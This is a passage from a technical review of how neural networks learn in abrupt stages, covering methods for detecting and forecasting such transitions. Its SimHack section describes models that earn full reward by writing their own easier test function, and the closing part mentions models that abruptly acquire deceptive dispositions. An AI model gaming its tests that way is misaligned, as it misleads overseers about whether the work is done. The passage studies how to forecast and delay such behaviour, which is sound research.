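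### A run with a trillion parameters

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 1-trillion-parameter base model. The average reward and answer length rose steadily during the first 2,800 steps. Part of the growth in length came from the training schedule, which doubled the maximum answer length every 800 steps. The smooth reward curve could hide sudden gains on individual problems, as a smooth average loss can.

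Tang and colleagues also tracked pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem succeeds. It rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept improving. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. But pass@1024 can also rise when a model gets better at problems it already solved on rare attempts. Increasing the success probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 raises pass@1024 from about 10% to 64%. The two phases could therefore be one process that affects rare successes first.

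Some of the clearest sudden changes in these experiments were failures. Tang and colleagues compared training runs on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters, using one program to generate answers and another to update the weights. Small numerical differences between the two programs grew during training. With the standard calculation, the reward crashed within about 800 steps. A common correction delayed the crash to around step 2,700, and a different correction prevented it. Removing a penalty that kept the model close to an earlier version of itself also caused a crash. The training procedure caused these collapses, much as too large a step causes loss spikes.

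### Equal scores, different responses to training

A model's score before reinforcement learning may be a poor predictor of how much it will improve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two OLMo checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of a set of artificial arithmetic problems. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

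They then trained checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B for 500 steps with either correct or random rewards. A random reward carries no information about which answer is right, but it can by chance reinforce useful behavior the model already has.

- After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward raised average accuracy by more than half a percentage point.
- By the end of pretraining, at 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of only 2.5%. Random rewards added 4.3 points.
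- After another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a later phase with more carefully chosen text, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

How much a model improves when trained with correct rewards can therefore change greatly during pretraining, even while the model's own accuracy remains low. The improvement also depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, training with correct rewards brought the model to 97.5% on questions about invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic.

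To test whether the difference came from the model or from the answers it generated, Mao and colleagues trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same answers with the same random rewards. The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average, regardless of which checkpoint had written the answers, so something in the model's weights must affect how it responds to training.

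The gains from random rewards are less reliable evidence of a new stage. At the first mid-training checkpoint, four of eight runs accounted for most of the gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three. Random rewards could also produce large gains when meaningless tokens replaced the arithmetic questions, as long as the instruction to solve a mathematics problem remained. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better use of existing skills or a more reliable way of writing answers.

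The sudden increase also coincided with a change in the training data. Training the last pretraining checkpoint on the old mixture for another 5 billion tokens would help show whether the new data caused the increase.

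## Detecting the boundaries between stages

Researchers found most of the stages described so far by eye, from bends in curves. Several methods automate this for finished runs. They measure different things, but all turn a series of checkpoints into a list of boundaries, and all can return boundaries for a run that has none. Predicting a boundary before it occurs is harder, because there are no later checkpoints to compare with.

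### Change points in a score

The simplest methods look for a step in a single series of scores. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a family of such methods. One version tries every checkpoint t as a boundary and calculates

CUSUM(t) = |average score after t − average score up to t|

The boundary is the checkpoint where the statistic is largest. For the scores 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the statistic is 0.6 after the first score, 0.75 after the second and 1 after the third, so the boundary falls after the third score, where the scores change from 0 to 1.

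Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, applied this version to a small model with the architecture of OPT, a family of language models from Meta. They trained it on 100 million words and tested its checkpoints on the 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP. Their score was the gap in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They also used a package called ruptures, which cuts a series into segments that are as uniform as possible. The average boundaries, in training steps, were:

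| Model's preference | Sets | CUSUM | Ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

One of the sets in the last row contrasts sentences such as "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with "Patrick is about to talk to". The phrase "is about" is far more common than "is irritating". Manna and colleagues suggest that such word pairs mislead the model early in training and that the error persists. They conclude that much of the model's grammar, both right and wrong, forms by about step 5,000 to 7,000.

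The two methods often disagree about individual sets. For one type of embedded question, CUSUM puts the boundary at step 350 and ruptures puts it at step 9,750. For one type of complex noun phrase, CUSUM puts it at step 28,000 and ruptures again puts it at 9,750. Manna and colleagues preferred CUSUM because it separated the three groups of sets more clearly. This is a weak reason because they had sorted the sets into those groups by early and late values of the same score, and a set whose score changes sign late tends to have a late boundary.

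This version of CUSUM also tends to place boundaries near the ends of a run. For the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the statistic is 3 at every possible boundary, so when scores follow a straight line, noise alone determines which boundary is chosen. Noise has the most influence near the ends, where one of the two averages covers few checkpoints. With 20 equally noisy checkpoints and no trend, the statistic varies about 1.7 times as much after the second checkpoint as after the tenth. The statistic is also largest at the start when a curve rises quickly and then levels off. The usual remedy is to multiply the statistic by √(t(T − t)/T) for a boundary after checkpoint t of T. Manna and colleagues excluded a few checkpoints at each end but did not use this weighting. Of the 23 sets that the model still got wrong at the end, 7 have a boundary at step 350.

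Change-point statistics require almost no additional compute once the scores have been calculated. They cannot detect changes that the score doesn't measure, and an average score can hide changes that a method such as POLCA would separate.

### Hidden states fitted to weight statistics

A hidden Markov model describes a series as a sequence of a few hidden states. Each state has its own typical measurements and fixed probabilities of being followed by each of the others. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, fitted such models to 14 statistics of a network's weights, including their average size and variance, using 40 seeds per task. A boundary is a checkpoint at which the most likely state changes. To set the number of states, they minimized the Bayesian information criterion,

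BIC = p ln N − 2 ln L

where p is the number of parameters in the hidden Markov model, N the number of observations and L the probability the model gives to them.

On modular addition, every run began in one state and reached low loss in another, but the routes differed. In the examples Hu and colleagues compare, the fastest run went directly between the two and the slowest passed through two extra states. They call a state a "detour" if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it learn more slowly. The share of time spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in learning time. Part of this relationship follows automatically, because a run that learns late must spend more of its checkpoints in the states before learning.

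Their interventions are better evidence that the states are meaningful. When they added layer normalization, which rescales the activity within a layer, and reduced the batch size, the transformer learned modular addition about 30 times faster and all runs took the same route. Removing two stabilizing components from an image classifier had the opposite effect, splitting its runs between a fast route that took about 3,500 steps on average and a slow one that took about 7,300.

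The method can miss a well-known transition. On modular addition, the training loss fell almost to zero inside the first state, so no boundary marks when the network memorized its training examples.

The fitted model can also divide smooth training into separate states, as it did for ordinary image classifiers that learned steadily, with no visible jumps and little difference between seeds. The BIC does not prevent this, because it only compares models with different numbers of states and never tests them against a model of smooth drift. If the measurements drift smoothly, the BIC will favor more states as checkpoints become denser, because the gain in fit grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, N, while the penalty grows only in proportion to ln N.

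Weight statistics take little compute to calculate, but 40 training runs take a lot. Elgaar and Amiri used a model of this kind to find phases shared across different data orderings, but took the number of states from earlier work.

### Paths through output space

Another approach tracks the network's outputs instead of its weights. At every checkpoint, the researcher records the outputs on the same set of inputs, which gives one long list of numbers per checkpoint. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions in which these lists vary most. A plot of the first two components shows training as a path, and sharp turns in the path are candidate boundaries. This method requires only forward passes, but it misses any change in mechanism that doesn't change the outputs.

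When a network's outputs are plotted on their first two principal components, the path can turn even where no stage begins or ends. If the outputs wander at random in a space with very many dimensions, these components follow, up to scale, cos(πs) and cos(2πs), where s is the fraction of checkpoints passed. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the path is a parabola that turns at the middle checkpoint. If the checkpoints are spaced logarithmically from step 10 to step 100,000, and the outputs move equally far between neighbouring ones, the turn comes at step 1,000.

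A random walk can therefore serve as a null model, showing what to expect when the structure in question is absent. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* for a different kind of series, the vectors a transformer uses to represent positions in a text. The plotted curves resembled those of a random walk. But the first principal component explained 94% of the variance, compared with about 61% for a random walk, so the vectors lay close to a single, possibly curved, line.

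### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, used earlier to measure a solution's complexity, describes how freely the weights can change without raising the loss much. Near a minimum w\*, the region where the loss is at most ε above its value at w\* has a volume that shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. In the simplest case, where the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on one weight, a weight that affects the loss quadratically adds ½ to λ, a weight that affects it through a fourth power adds ¼, and a weight that doesn't affect it adds nothing.

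To estimate λ at a checkpoint, Hoogland and colleagues took many noisy training steps from it while pulling the weights back towards it, and measured how far the loss rose on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

where nβ is a constant they chose. They then smoothed the curve of estimates and placed a boundary wherever its slope, measured against the logarithm of training time, was zero or close to it. Their stages are thus periods in which λ changes, separated by pauses, whereas a stage in the sense used so far is a period in which the network's solution stays the same.

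Estimating λ takes a lot of computation. For a language model with only 3 million parameters, the estimates took about 200 hours on one high-end processor, although a reduced version for additional seeds took about 2 hours per run on a different type of chip. The theory defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) say in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* that they can't guarantee the estimated values are accurate for transformers, but have reason to trust their ranking.

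### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues' language model had two layers of attention and no MLP blocks. They found five stages:

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | To use position; common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads |
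| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

At about step 900, the model's predictions most closely matched those based on pairs of neighbouring tokens, and its loss was only 0.3 above the lowest possible for such predictions. Removing its positional information made almost no difference before that step but worsened its predictions afterwards. During the second stage, the attention heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read each other's output, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of the circuit.

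The second transformer, with 50,000 parameters, learned in-context regression like that studied by Carroll and colleagues, except that every prompt used a new task instead of one from a fixed set.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned to answer about zero, the best guess without the prompt |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to use the prompt |
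| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Got worse on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Got worse still on such inputs |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | No significant change found |

During the third and fourth stages, many weights in the model's last normalization layer went to zero, so the model's output depended on only a few dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues think this partly explains why λ fell.

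The loss curve clearly shows the regression model's boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000, but not the two later ones. The language model's loss curve doesn't clearly show any of its four boundaries. Curvature, a familiar measure of how flat the loss surface is, reveals only one of the regression model's four boundaries.

All five seeds of the regression model went through the same five stages. All five seeds of the language model went through its first four stages, but the last stage split further in three of them.

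The evidence is strongest for the early stages, where the model's predictions changed in a recognizable way. It is weaker for the boundary at step 8,500, because attention to the previous token rose both before and after it. Hoogland and colleagues haven't shown that changes in λ cause changes in behaviour, and they call their evidence suggestive. The periods of falling λ are also hard to explain with saddle-to-saddle theory, in which solutions become steadily more complex.

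### Following single heads

A coefficient for the whole model can't show which part changed. Wang and colleagues therefore measured a coefficient for each attention head by varying only that head's weights, in the same kind of two-layer language model. Heads with different functions had differently shaped curves over training. Grouping the curves by shape alone recovered the types of head, such as previous-token heads and induction heads, that the researchers had identified separately from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule ended with low coefficients, and heads that had memorized many token sequences ended with high ones.

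The model's two induction heads had almost equal coefficients when the loss was calculated on general text, but one head's coefficient was clearly higher when the loss was calculated on computer code. As expected from the measurement, disabling that head most harmed the model's handling of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

The most useful result for finding boundaries is that several first-layer heads changed roles while the induction circuit was forming. They stopped storing simple token sequences and began to support second-layer heads that handle more complex ones, such as nested brackets. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this by disabling the connection between the two layers at different checkpoints. The stage named after induction heads therefore contains at least one other reorganization, in heads that the whole-model label leaves out.

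### A change of regime in Pythia-1.4B

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, looked for a boundary in the way documents are represented from layer to layer. They ran 96 long documents through a model and described each one, at each layer, by two numbers:

u = |δ|²/√(tr C²) and d = (tr C)²/tr C²

Here δ is the difference between a document's average hidden state and the average over the other documents, C is the covariance of the hidden states within the document, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Documents are easy to tell apart when u is large. If a document's hidden states vary equally in k directions, d equals k.

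In eight trained models, the documents' states soon entered a small region around u = 1.1 and d = 117 and stayed there through the remaining layers. In 148 of 156 runs with random weights, most of the states ended up outside it. Song and colleagues then measured 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. Almost none of the states in the later layers were in the region at step 256, but the great majority were by step 512. In the same interval, the tendency of each layer to continue the previous layer's movement dropped from about 0.5 to about zero. The rate at which documents' paths draw together became positive without a jump.

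Song and colleagues interpret the change as a phase transition, but Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so they could not distinguish an abrupt change from a steady one over those 256 steps. They also studied only one run at one model size, so they could not test the effect of increasing size, as the strict sense of "phase transition" requires.

In the untrained model (step 0), 89% of later-layer states were already in the region, so this share alone would suggest another boundary near the start. Song and colleagues assign step 0 to the earlier regime because its documents were still drifting steadily in one direction from layer to layer. The method needs only forward passes, but it doesn't show which skills changed.

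### Time axes and learning-rate schedules

The choice between a linear and a logarithmic time axis can create or remove a boundary. The slope of λ against ln t is t × dλ/dt, so the same change per step gives a slope 20 times as steep at step 20,000 as at step 1,000. Peaks and troughs in the curve occur at the same step on either axis, apart from effects of smoothing. Whether a pause in a steady rise or fall counts as a boundary depends on the axis and on how close to zero the slope must be.

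Only four of Hoogland and colleagues' eight boundaries are peaks or troughs in λ: steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model, and steps 40,000 and 320,000 in regression. At the other four, λ moves in the same direction before and after the boundary. The regression boundary at step 126,000 has the least support, since λ falls on both sides, the normalization weights shrink on both sides, and the boundary isn't visible in the loss.

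Agreement across seeds does not rule out the learning-rate schedule as a cause, because all the seeds normally share it. In Manna and colleagues' run, the learning rate was scheduled to rise for 32,000 steps and the last checkpoint was at step 30,800, so it rose throughout the period they studied. They found that weight sizes in different layers began to diverge between steps 4,000 and 6,000, close to the boundary they found in grammar. Both changes might depend on how high the learning rate had climbed, so the divergence may not be independent evidence for the boundary. Forked runs with a different schedule would test this.

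### Null models and agreement between methods

A null model for stage detection would be a set of artificial curves with the same overall trend and noise as the real run but no stages. Running the detection procedure on them with the same checkpoints, smoothing and thresholds would show how many boundaries it returns when there are no stages. If it often returns four, finding four in a real run is no evidence of stages. Hu and colleagues' ordinary image classifiers could serve as a natural control. It would be useful to know how many boundaries the procedure detects in them using the local learning coefficient.

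Agreement between methods also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a run has four boundaries, and an event counts as a match if it is no further from a boundary than 10% of the time axis. The four windows can cover 80% of the axis, in which case most randomly placed events would match. Shifting all the boundaries along the axis by the same amount and counting the matches at each shift would show whether the original boundaries match more events than the shifted ones do.

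Agreement between methods is stronger evidence of a boundary when the methods use different measurements. The two jumps Song and colleagues found both come from the same paths through the layers, so they are weaker evidence than a jump in the weights and a jump in test scores would be. Methods can also agree because they use the same checkpoints. Fehlauer and colleagues found that smaller Pythia models trained from different seeds begin to diverge at about step 256, which fits Song and colleagues' boundary. But up to step 512, Pythia's checkpoints after the first are at powers of two, so two methods can place an early change in only a few intervals.

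## Predicting a transition before it happens

A forecast has to be specific enough to be wrong. For example, a forecaster could predict at step 5,500 that the model will learn to copy between steps 6,325 and 6,625, with 90% probability. The statement "this model will soon learn to copy" can't be tested because "soon" sets no deadline.

### What a forecast has to state

Howe (2026) argues in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that researchers have proposed many warning signals for abrupt learning but have not scored any of them as forecasts.

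Scoring a prediction requires defining the event in advance. Howe originally counted a skill as learned when a run reached half of its own highest score, but a late outlier in one Pythia model made that definition unreliable. A fixed threshold avoids this problem.

The lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the transition. A rule can rank runs perfectly by when they will learn a skill and still be useless for prediction if its alarm comes only as the skill appears. The forecaster also has to check the stated probability on new runs, where about nine in ten of the 90% ranges should contain the step at which the transition happens.

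The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without a transition in which the alarm goes off. Measuring it requires runs in which the transition can't happen, since a run that ended too soon might have been about to change. Even a low rate can make most alarms false. Suppose an alarm precedes 95% of transitions and goes off in 5% of other runs. If 20 of 1,000 runs are heading for the transition, there will be 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

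### From the training set-up

The earliest possible forecast uses only what developers know before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider looked for one in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, first released in November 2025. They fitted a formula to 35 models, of which they had trained 29 themselves and taken six from the Pythia family:

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000

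Here U is the number of updates before induction heads form, B is the number of sequences in a batch, and C is the context length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference to U between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23%, but the model trains on 55% more tokens before the heads form.

For Pythia, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048, so U is 574,000/(13.0 × 113), or about 390 updates. At 2.1 million tokens per update, that is 0.8 billion tokens. In Howe's measurements, the jump came later. The Pythia models could hardly copy at 1.07 billion tokens (step 512), but they copied well at the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens.

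The gap is partly due to different definitions of the event. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight lines to the curve of the best head's attention score and take the first bend, where the rise begins. Howe dates the event to when the model can copy, which happened somewhere between those two checkpoints. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap. The best induction score was still only 0.019 at step 512, so the rise seems to have begun at least 30% later than the formula predicts.

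Errors of that size are normal for this formula, as its predictions for six of the set-ups that Aoyama and colleagues trained with three seeds show:

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Observed updates (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
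| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed numbers of tokens, which makes the formula look more precise than it is. Both numbers are updates multiplied by B × C, so they would correlate across such different set-ups even if the predicted updates were poor. Their cross-validation is a better guide. Formulas fitted to 28 models explained 77–93% of the variation in log updates among the other seven. Even this may overstate the formula's accuracy, because all six Pythia models share one batch size and context length, so when one was held out, the models used for fitting probably included others with the same settings.

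The formula also omits the learning rate, which was the same in all of Aoyama and colleagues' models, and it may fail for long contexts. Zucchet and colleagues found that longer contexts lengthen the plateau in associative recall, whereas here they shorten it. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context gives the model more tokens per update and more repetition, but also makes the right token harder to find. In one series of runs, the heads seemed to form later again at the longest contexts, perhaps because that difficulty had begun to outweigh the benefits.

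Repeated word pairs mainly affect whether induction heads form. In ordinary text, raising the share of passages with a repeated pair made the attention score rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began. Aoyama and colleagues then trained 60 models on generated text, varying two properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. Induction heads formed roughly when

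reliability > 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Reliability has to exceed about 0.2 at a frequency of 0.5, and about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1. This boundary doesn't apply directly to ordinary text. Web text cut into 64-token passages has a frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07, far below the boundary, but models trained on such passages still form induction heads.

### From a half-built circuit

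A formula based on the training setup predicts the same transition step for every seed. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on a generated language, changing only the seed, and they learned to copy at different steps, from 5,650 to 7,400. To predict these differences, Howe watched for the previous-token head, the part of the induction circuit that the induction head depends on. Howe treated a previous-token score of 0.10 in a first-layer head as the warning of a transition.

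The time of the alarm had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the time the model learned to copy. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the wait. An alarm based on the training loss, whose threshold Howe chose with hindsight, ranked the runs equally well. But its median lead was only 50 steps, so it detected the transition in progress. Early improvement in copying was almost uncorrelated with timing (−0.03).

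Howe also did 15 training runs in which the skill could not form. Ten used a version of the language without repetition, and five used a model with only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs.

The next step was to test the rule on new runs without changing any part of it. It predicted that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction held for all ten seeds of a wider model trained on text with less repetition, and for nine of ten seeds trained on a different generated language.

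### A language that breaks the rule

In Howe's first language, the next token depends only on the current one, so attention to the previous token helps only with copying. Howe then built a "trap" language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one. In this language, a previous-token head helps a model predict the next token even if the model can never learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten runs in which induction was impossible.

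A combined rule, which Howe had written down beforehand, worked better. It raised an alarm only when a previous-token head and some early improvement in copying were both present at the same evaluation. It produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and ranked ten normal runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. However, with only ten blocked runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

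The fixed interval failed too. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and event. Across 80 runs, the alarm came after a median of 84% of the time to the event, so Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a multiple:

1.11 × alarm time ≤ event time ≤ 1.36 × alarm time

This range contained the event in all five runs at a new learning rate, but it is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a range from about 6,100 to 7,500, which is 1,375 steps wide. The event times across the 30 original seeds spanned only 1,750 steps, so someone who had seen a few earlier runs of that set-up could predict the event almost as well without an alarm. The multiple is more useful when the set-up has changed and there are no earlier runs from which to estimate the wait.

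Howe's study is the strictest test of a within-run forecast described here, but it has a single author and covers one skill in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Howe recorded the predictions in a public repository before the runs, but no third party held them. The most important limitation is that researchers had already worked out how induction heads form. The previous-token head also appears before the copying skill in public checkpoints from two generations of OLMo, which supports the order in larger models. These checkpoints can't test the timing, because each model has only one run.

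### From smaller runs

Researchers can forecast reward hacking without knowing the circuit behind it, if they can recognize the hacks. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers are hacks. Their models solve programming problems whose instructions mention, but don't show, a function that will test the solution. A model can write its own, easier version of the test and receive full reward.

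A higher rate of hacking before training did not always mean an earlier takeover. The order of the problems, the number of answers sampled per problem and the learning rate also affected the timing, which varied between runs with the same settings. Deng and colleagues therefore simulate training instead of extrapolating from the initial rate.

For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack or something else. At every simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form,

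new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and β adds new ones. Both depend on the answers just drawn, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacks on other problems more likely. Deng and colleagues estimated these effects from ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then simulated eight recipes for a model with 4 billion parameters, 100 times each, and compared the results with ten real runs per recipe.

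| | SimHack | Five real runs of the target recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the early-onset estimate | 7.9% | 8.3% |

SimHack can outperform real runs because five runs give a noisy estimate of the median. Its advantage nearly disappears in the last row, which covers the step by which a fifth of runs have been taken over. That step matters more to a developer who wants to stop in time.

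The 11.3% average also includes one recipe for which both methods have an error of exactly zero. Deng and colleagues assign the last training step to any run that never reaches the threshold, so the zero probably means that hacking seldom or never took over in that recipe. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

They also designed problem orders to delay hacking and used the simulator to choose four of them. In real training, these orders delayed the point at which hacking took over by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. They didn't train with the rejected orders, so it isn't clear how much of the delay came from the designs and how much from using the simulator to choose among them.

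The method saves compute only if developers reuse it. The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for an average run of the larger model. Estimating the starting probabilities took 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, roughly 20 times as many as a typical run of the larger model generates. Both models are small by current standards, and all the recipes use the same pool of problems. The simulator also can't represent a hack that the detector misses.

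### Critical slowing down

The most general warning signal comes from the study of systems with tipping points, such as lakes and climates. Let x be a small deviation from a stable state, which the system corrects at rate λ while random disturbances of strength σ push it around:

dx/dt = −λx + σ × noise

The system recovers from a disturbance in a time of about 1/λ. Its variance is σ²/2λ, and the correlation between values a time τ apart is e^(−λτ). If the state gradually loses its stability, λ approaches zero, so recovery slows while variance and correlation rise, which is called critical slowing down. When λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold and the correlation over one unit of time rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Researchers have used critical slowing down as a warning of changes including ecological shifts, climate tipping points and epileptic seizures (*TokaMind for Power Grid*,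 2026).

Whether a transition gives early warning depends on how it happens. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that abrupt shifts and critical slowing down can each occur without the other. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, give simple ecological models in which the usual signals do not appear before a collapse. A system can also jump to another state purely by chance, and *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) concludes that such jumps may never be detectable in advance.

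A more basic problem is that the signal may not apply to many training plateaus. It appears when a stable state is losing its stability, but a network near a saddle is already unstable because the loss decreases in at least one direction. In the linear networks described earlier, a weak mode grows at the constant rate 2s from the start, and the plateau ends when the mode becomes large enough to affect the loss, so no recovery rate approaches zero beforehand. The theory fits better when a developer slowly changes a control parameter, such as the regularization strength, and lets the network settle at each value.

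### General signals for grokking

Some researchers have looked for warning signs in the loss itself. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on arithmetic and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during the first 400 steps. They removed the slow trend and added up the energy at all remaining frequencies. Plotted against learning rate and weight decay, this energy resembled validation accuracy after 10,000 steps.

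This could save developers from long runs that never generalize, but it predicts only whether a network will generalize, not when. Notsawo and colleagues give no threshold or false-alarm rate, and they note that large learning rates can increase the oscillations without leading to grokking. They also count every run that generalizes as grokking, even without a long delay.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses a signal that depends on the curvature of the loss surface. From one checkpoint, Xu trains on batch A and then batch B, then returns to the checkpoint and trains on B and then A. Without curvature, both orders would lead to the same weights. The signal is the distance between the two results, divided by the sizes of the two steps. It rose before grokking in nearly every run on two tasks, translating commands into actions and tracking the depth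 of nested brackets. Strengthening the effect of batch order sometimes made grokking come sooner, and suppressing it delayed grokking, so the signal may reflect part of the cause.

However, the signal is a weak predictor of when grokking will happen. In the bracket task, three runs with different learning rates all showed the signal at step 1,000 but grokked at steps 1,200, 10,800 and 44,000. With the learning rate fixed at 0.0001, the seed with the earliest signal grokked last, and the seed with the latest signal grokked first.

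Xu reports that the lead, which is the grokking time minus the time of the signal, grows slightly faster than in proportion to the grokking time. But the lead would also grow faster than in proportion if the signal always came at step 1,000 and so contained no information about when a run would grok. It would be 1,000 steps for a run that grokked at step 2,000 and 99,000 for one that grokked at step 100,000. Xu also mentions a 30- to 50-fold rise during modular arithmetic runs that did not grok. This is more than the tenfold rise the alarm requires, although the alarm also requires a minimum absolute level.

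Hennick and Corlouer (2026) compute their signals from the eigenvalues of a matrix. One signal is a "heat capacity", named after a physical quantity that often peaks at a phase transition. According to Howe, they tested such signals on four kinds of transition but reported no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler rules. The signals might still work, but there is no evidence yet of how well they predict transitions.

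### Why signals chosen afterwards tend to fail

Researchers usually find a warning signal by looking back from a known transition. This shows how often the signal precedes a transition, but a forecaster needs to know how likely a transition is once the signal appears. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that tipped purely by chance. When they selected only the runs that had tipped, common warning signals appeared too often, even though none of the systems was approaching a tipping point.

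*Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that rising variability preceded every known financial market crash it examined, but that seven other strong rises led to no crash. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals but never have a critical transition.

Choosing among many measurements makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher tracks 200 quantities unrelated to a transition, and each has a 20% chance of rising shortly before it. Across three independent runs, one or two of the 200 will probably rise by chance before all three transitions.

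Howe had a similar failure in an earlier set of grokking experiments. A spectral signal that needed no labelled data seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But it produced false alarms in new runs, and it turned out to respond mostly to Howe's changes to the training procedure.

### Skills with no known precursor

The induction-head formula and SimHack both work without a known circuit, but they need earlier runs in which the same event happened. If smaller models already show a behaviour, developers could collect such runs and forecast a range of onset times, but they have no data to fit for a behaviour that no model has shown.

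Researchers could still measure partial progress, such as the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer, and extrapolate it. This could show that a model is approaching a transition, but it might not show when the transition will happen, since early improvement in copying hardly predicted the timing in Howe's first language. The training procedure might also change the relationship between partial progress and success.

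Researchers cannot forecast when a model will learn a skill that nobody has named, because they have not defined an event to predict. A general warning signal might still indicate that something inside the model is about to change, but a large language model learns so many skills that this is probably true for most of its training.

General signals would be more convincing if they passed a blind test on transitions whose precursors are already known. One team could train many runs, including some in which the skill can't form, and give other researchers only the early checkpoints, without describing the skill. Before seeing the later checkpoints, the forecasters would have to predict a time range for the transition in each run, or predict that none would occur.

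## What abrupt training means for anticipating dangerous capabilities

The safety worry about abrupt learning comes down to a short argument:

1. Some dangerous abilities or dispositions arrive abruptly during training.
2. Developers test their models only at intervals.
3. A model can therefore become dangerous between two tests, and the earlier test may give no warning.

The evidence for the first premise is much better for dispositions (things a model tends to do, such as deceiving its users) than for abilities (things it can do, such as finding flaws in software).

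The argument also relies on the unstated premise that the model can cause harm before the next test. This is usually false for misuse by the public, because a thorough test just before release will find a dangerous ability whether it took a month or an hour to develop. Holding back a release works equally well against gradual and abrupt gains. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

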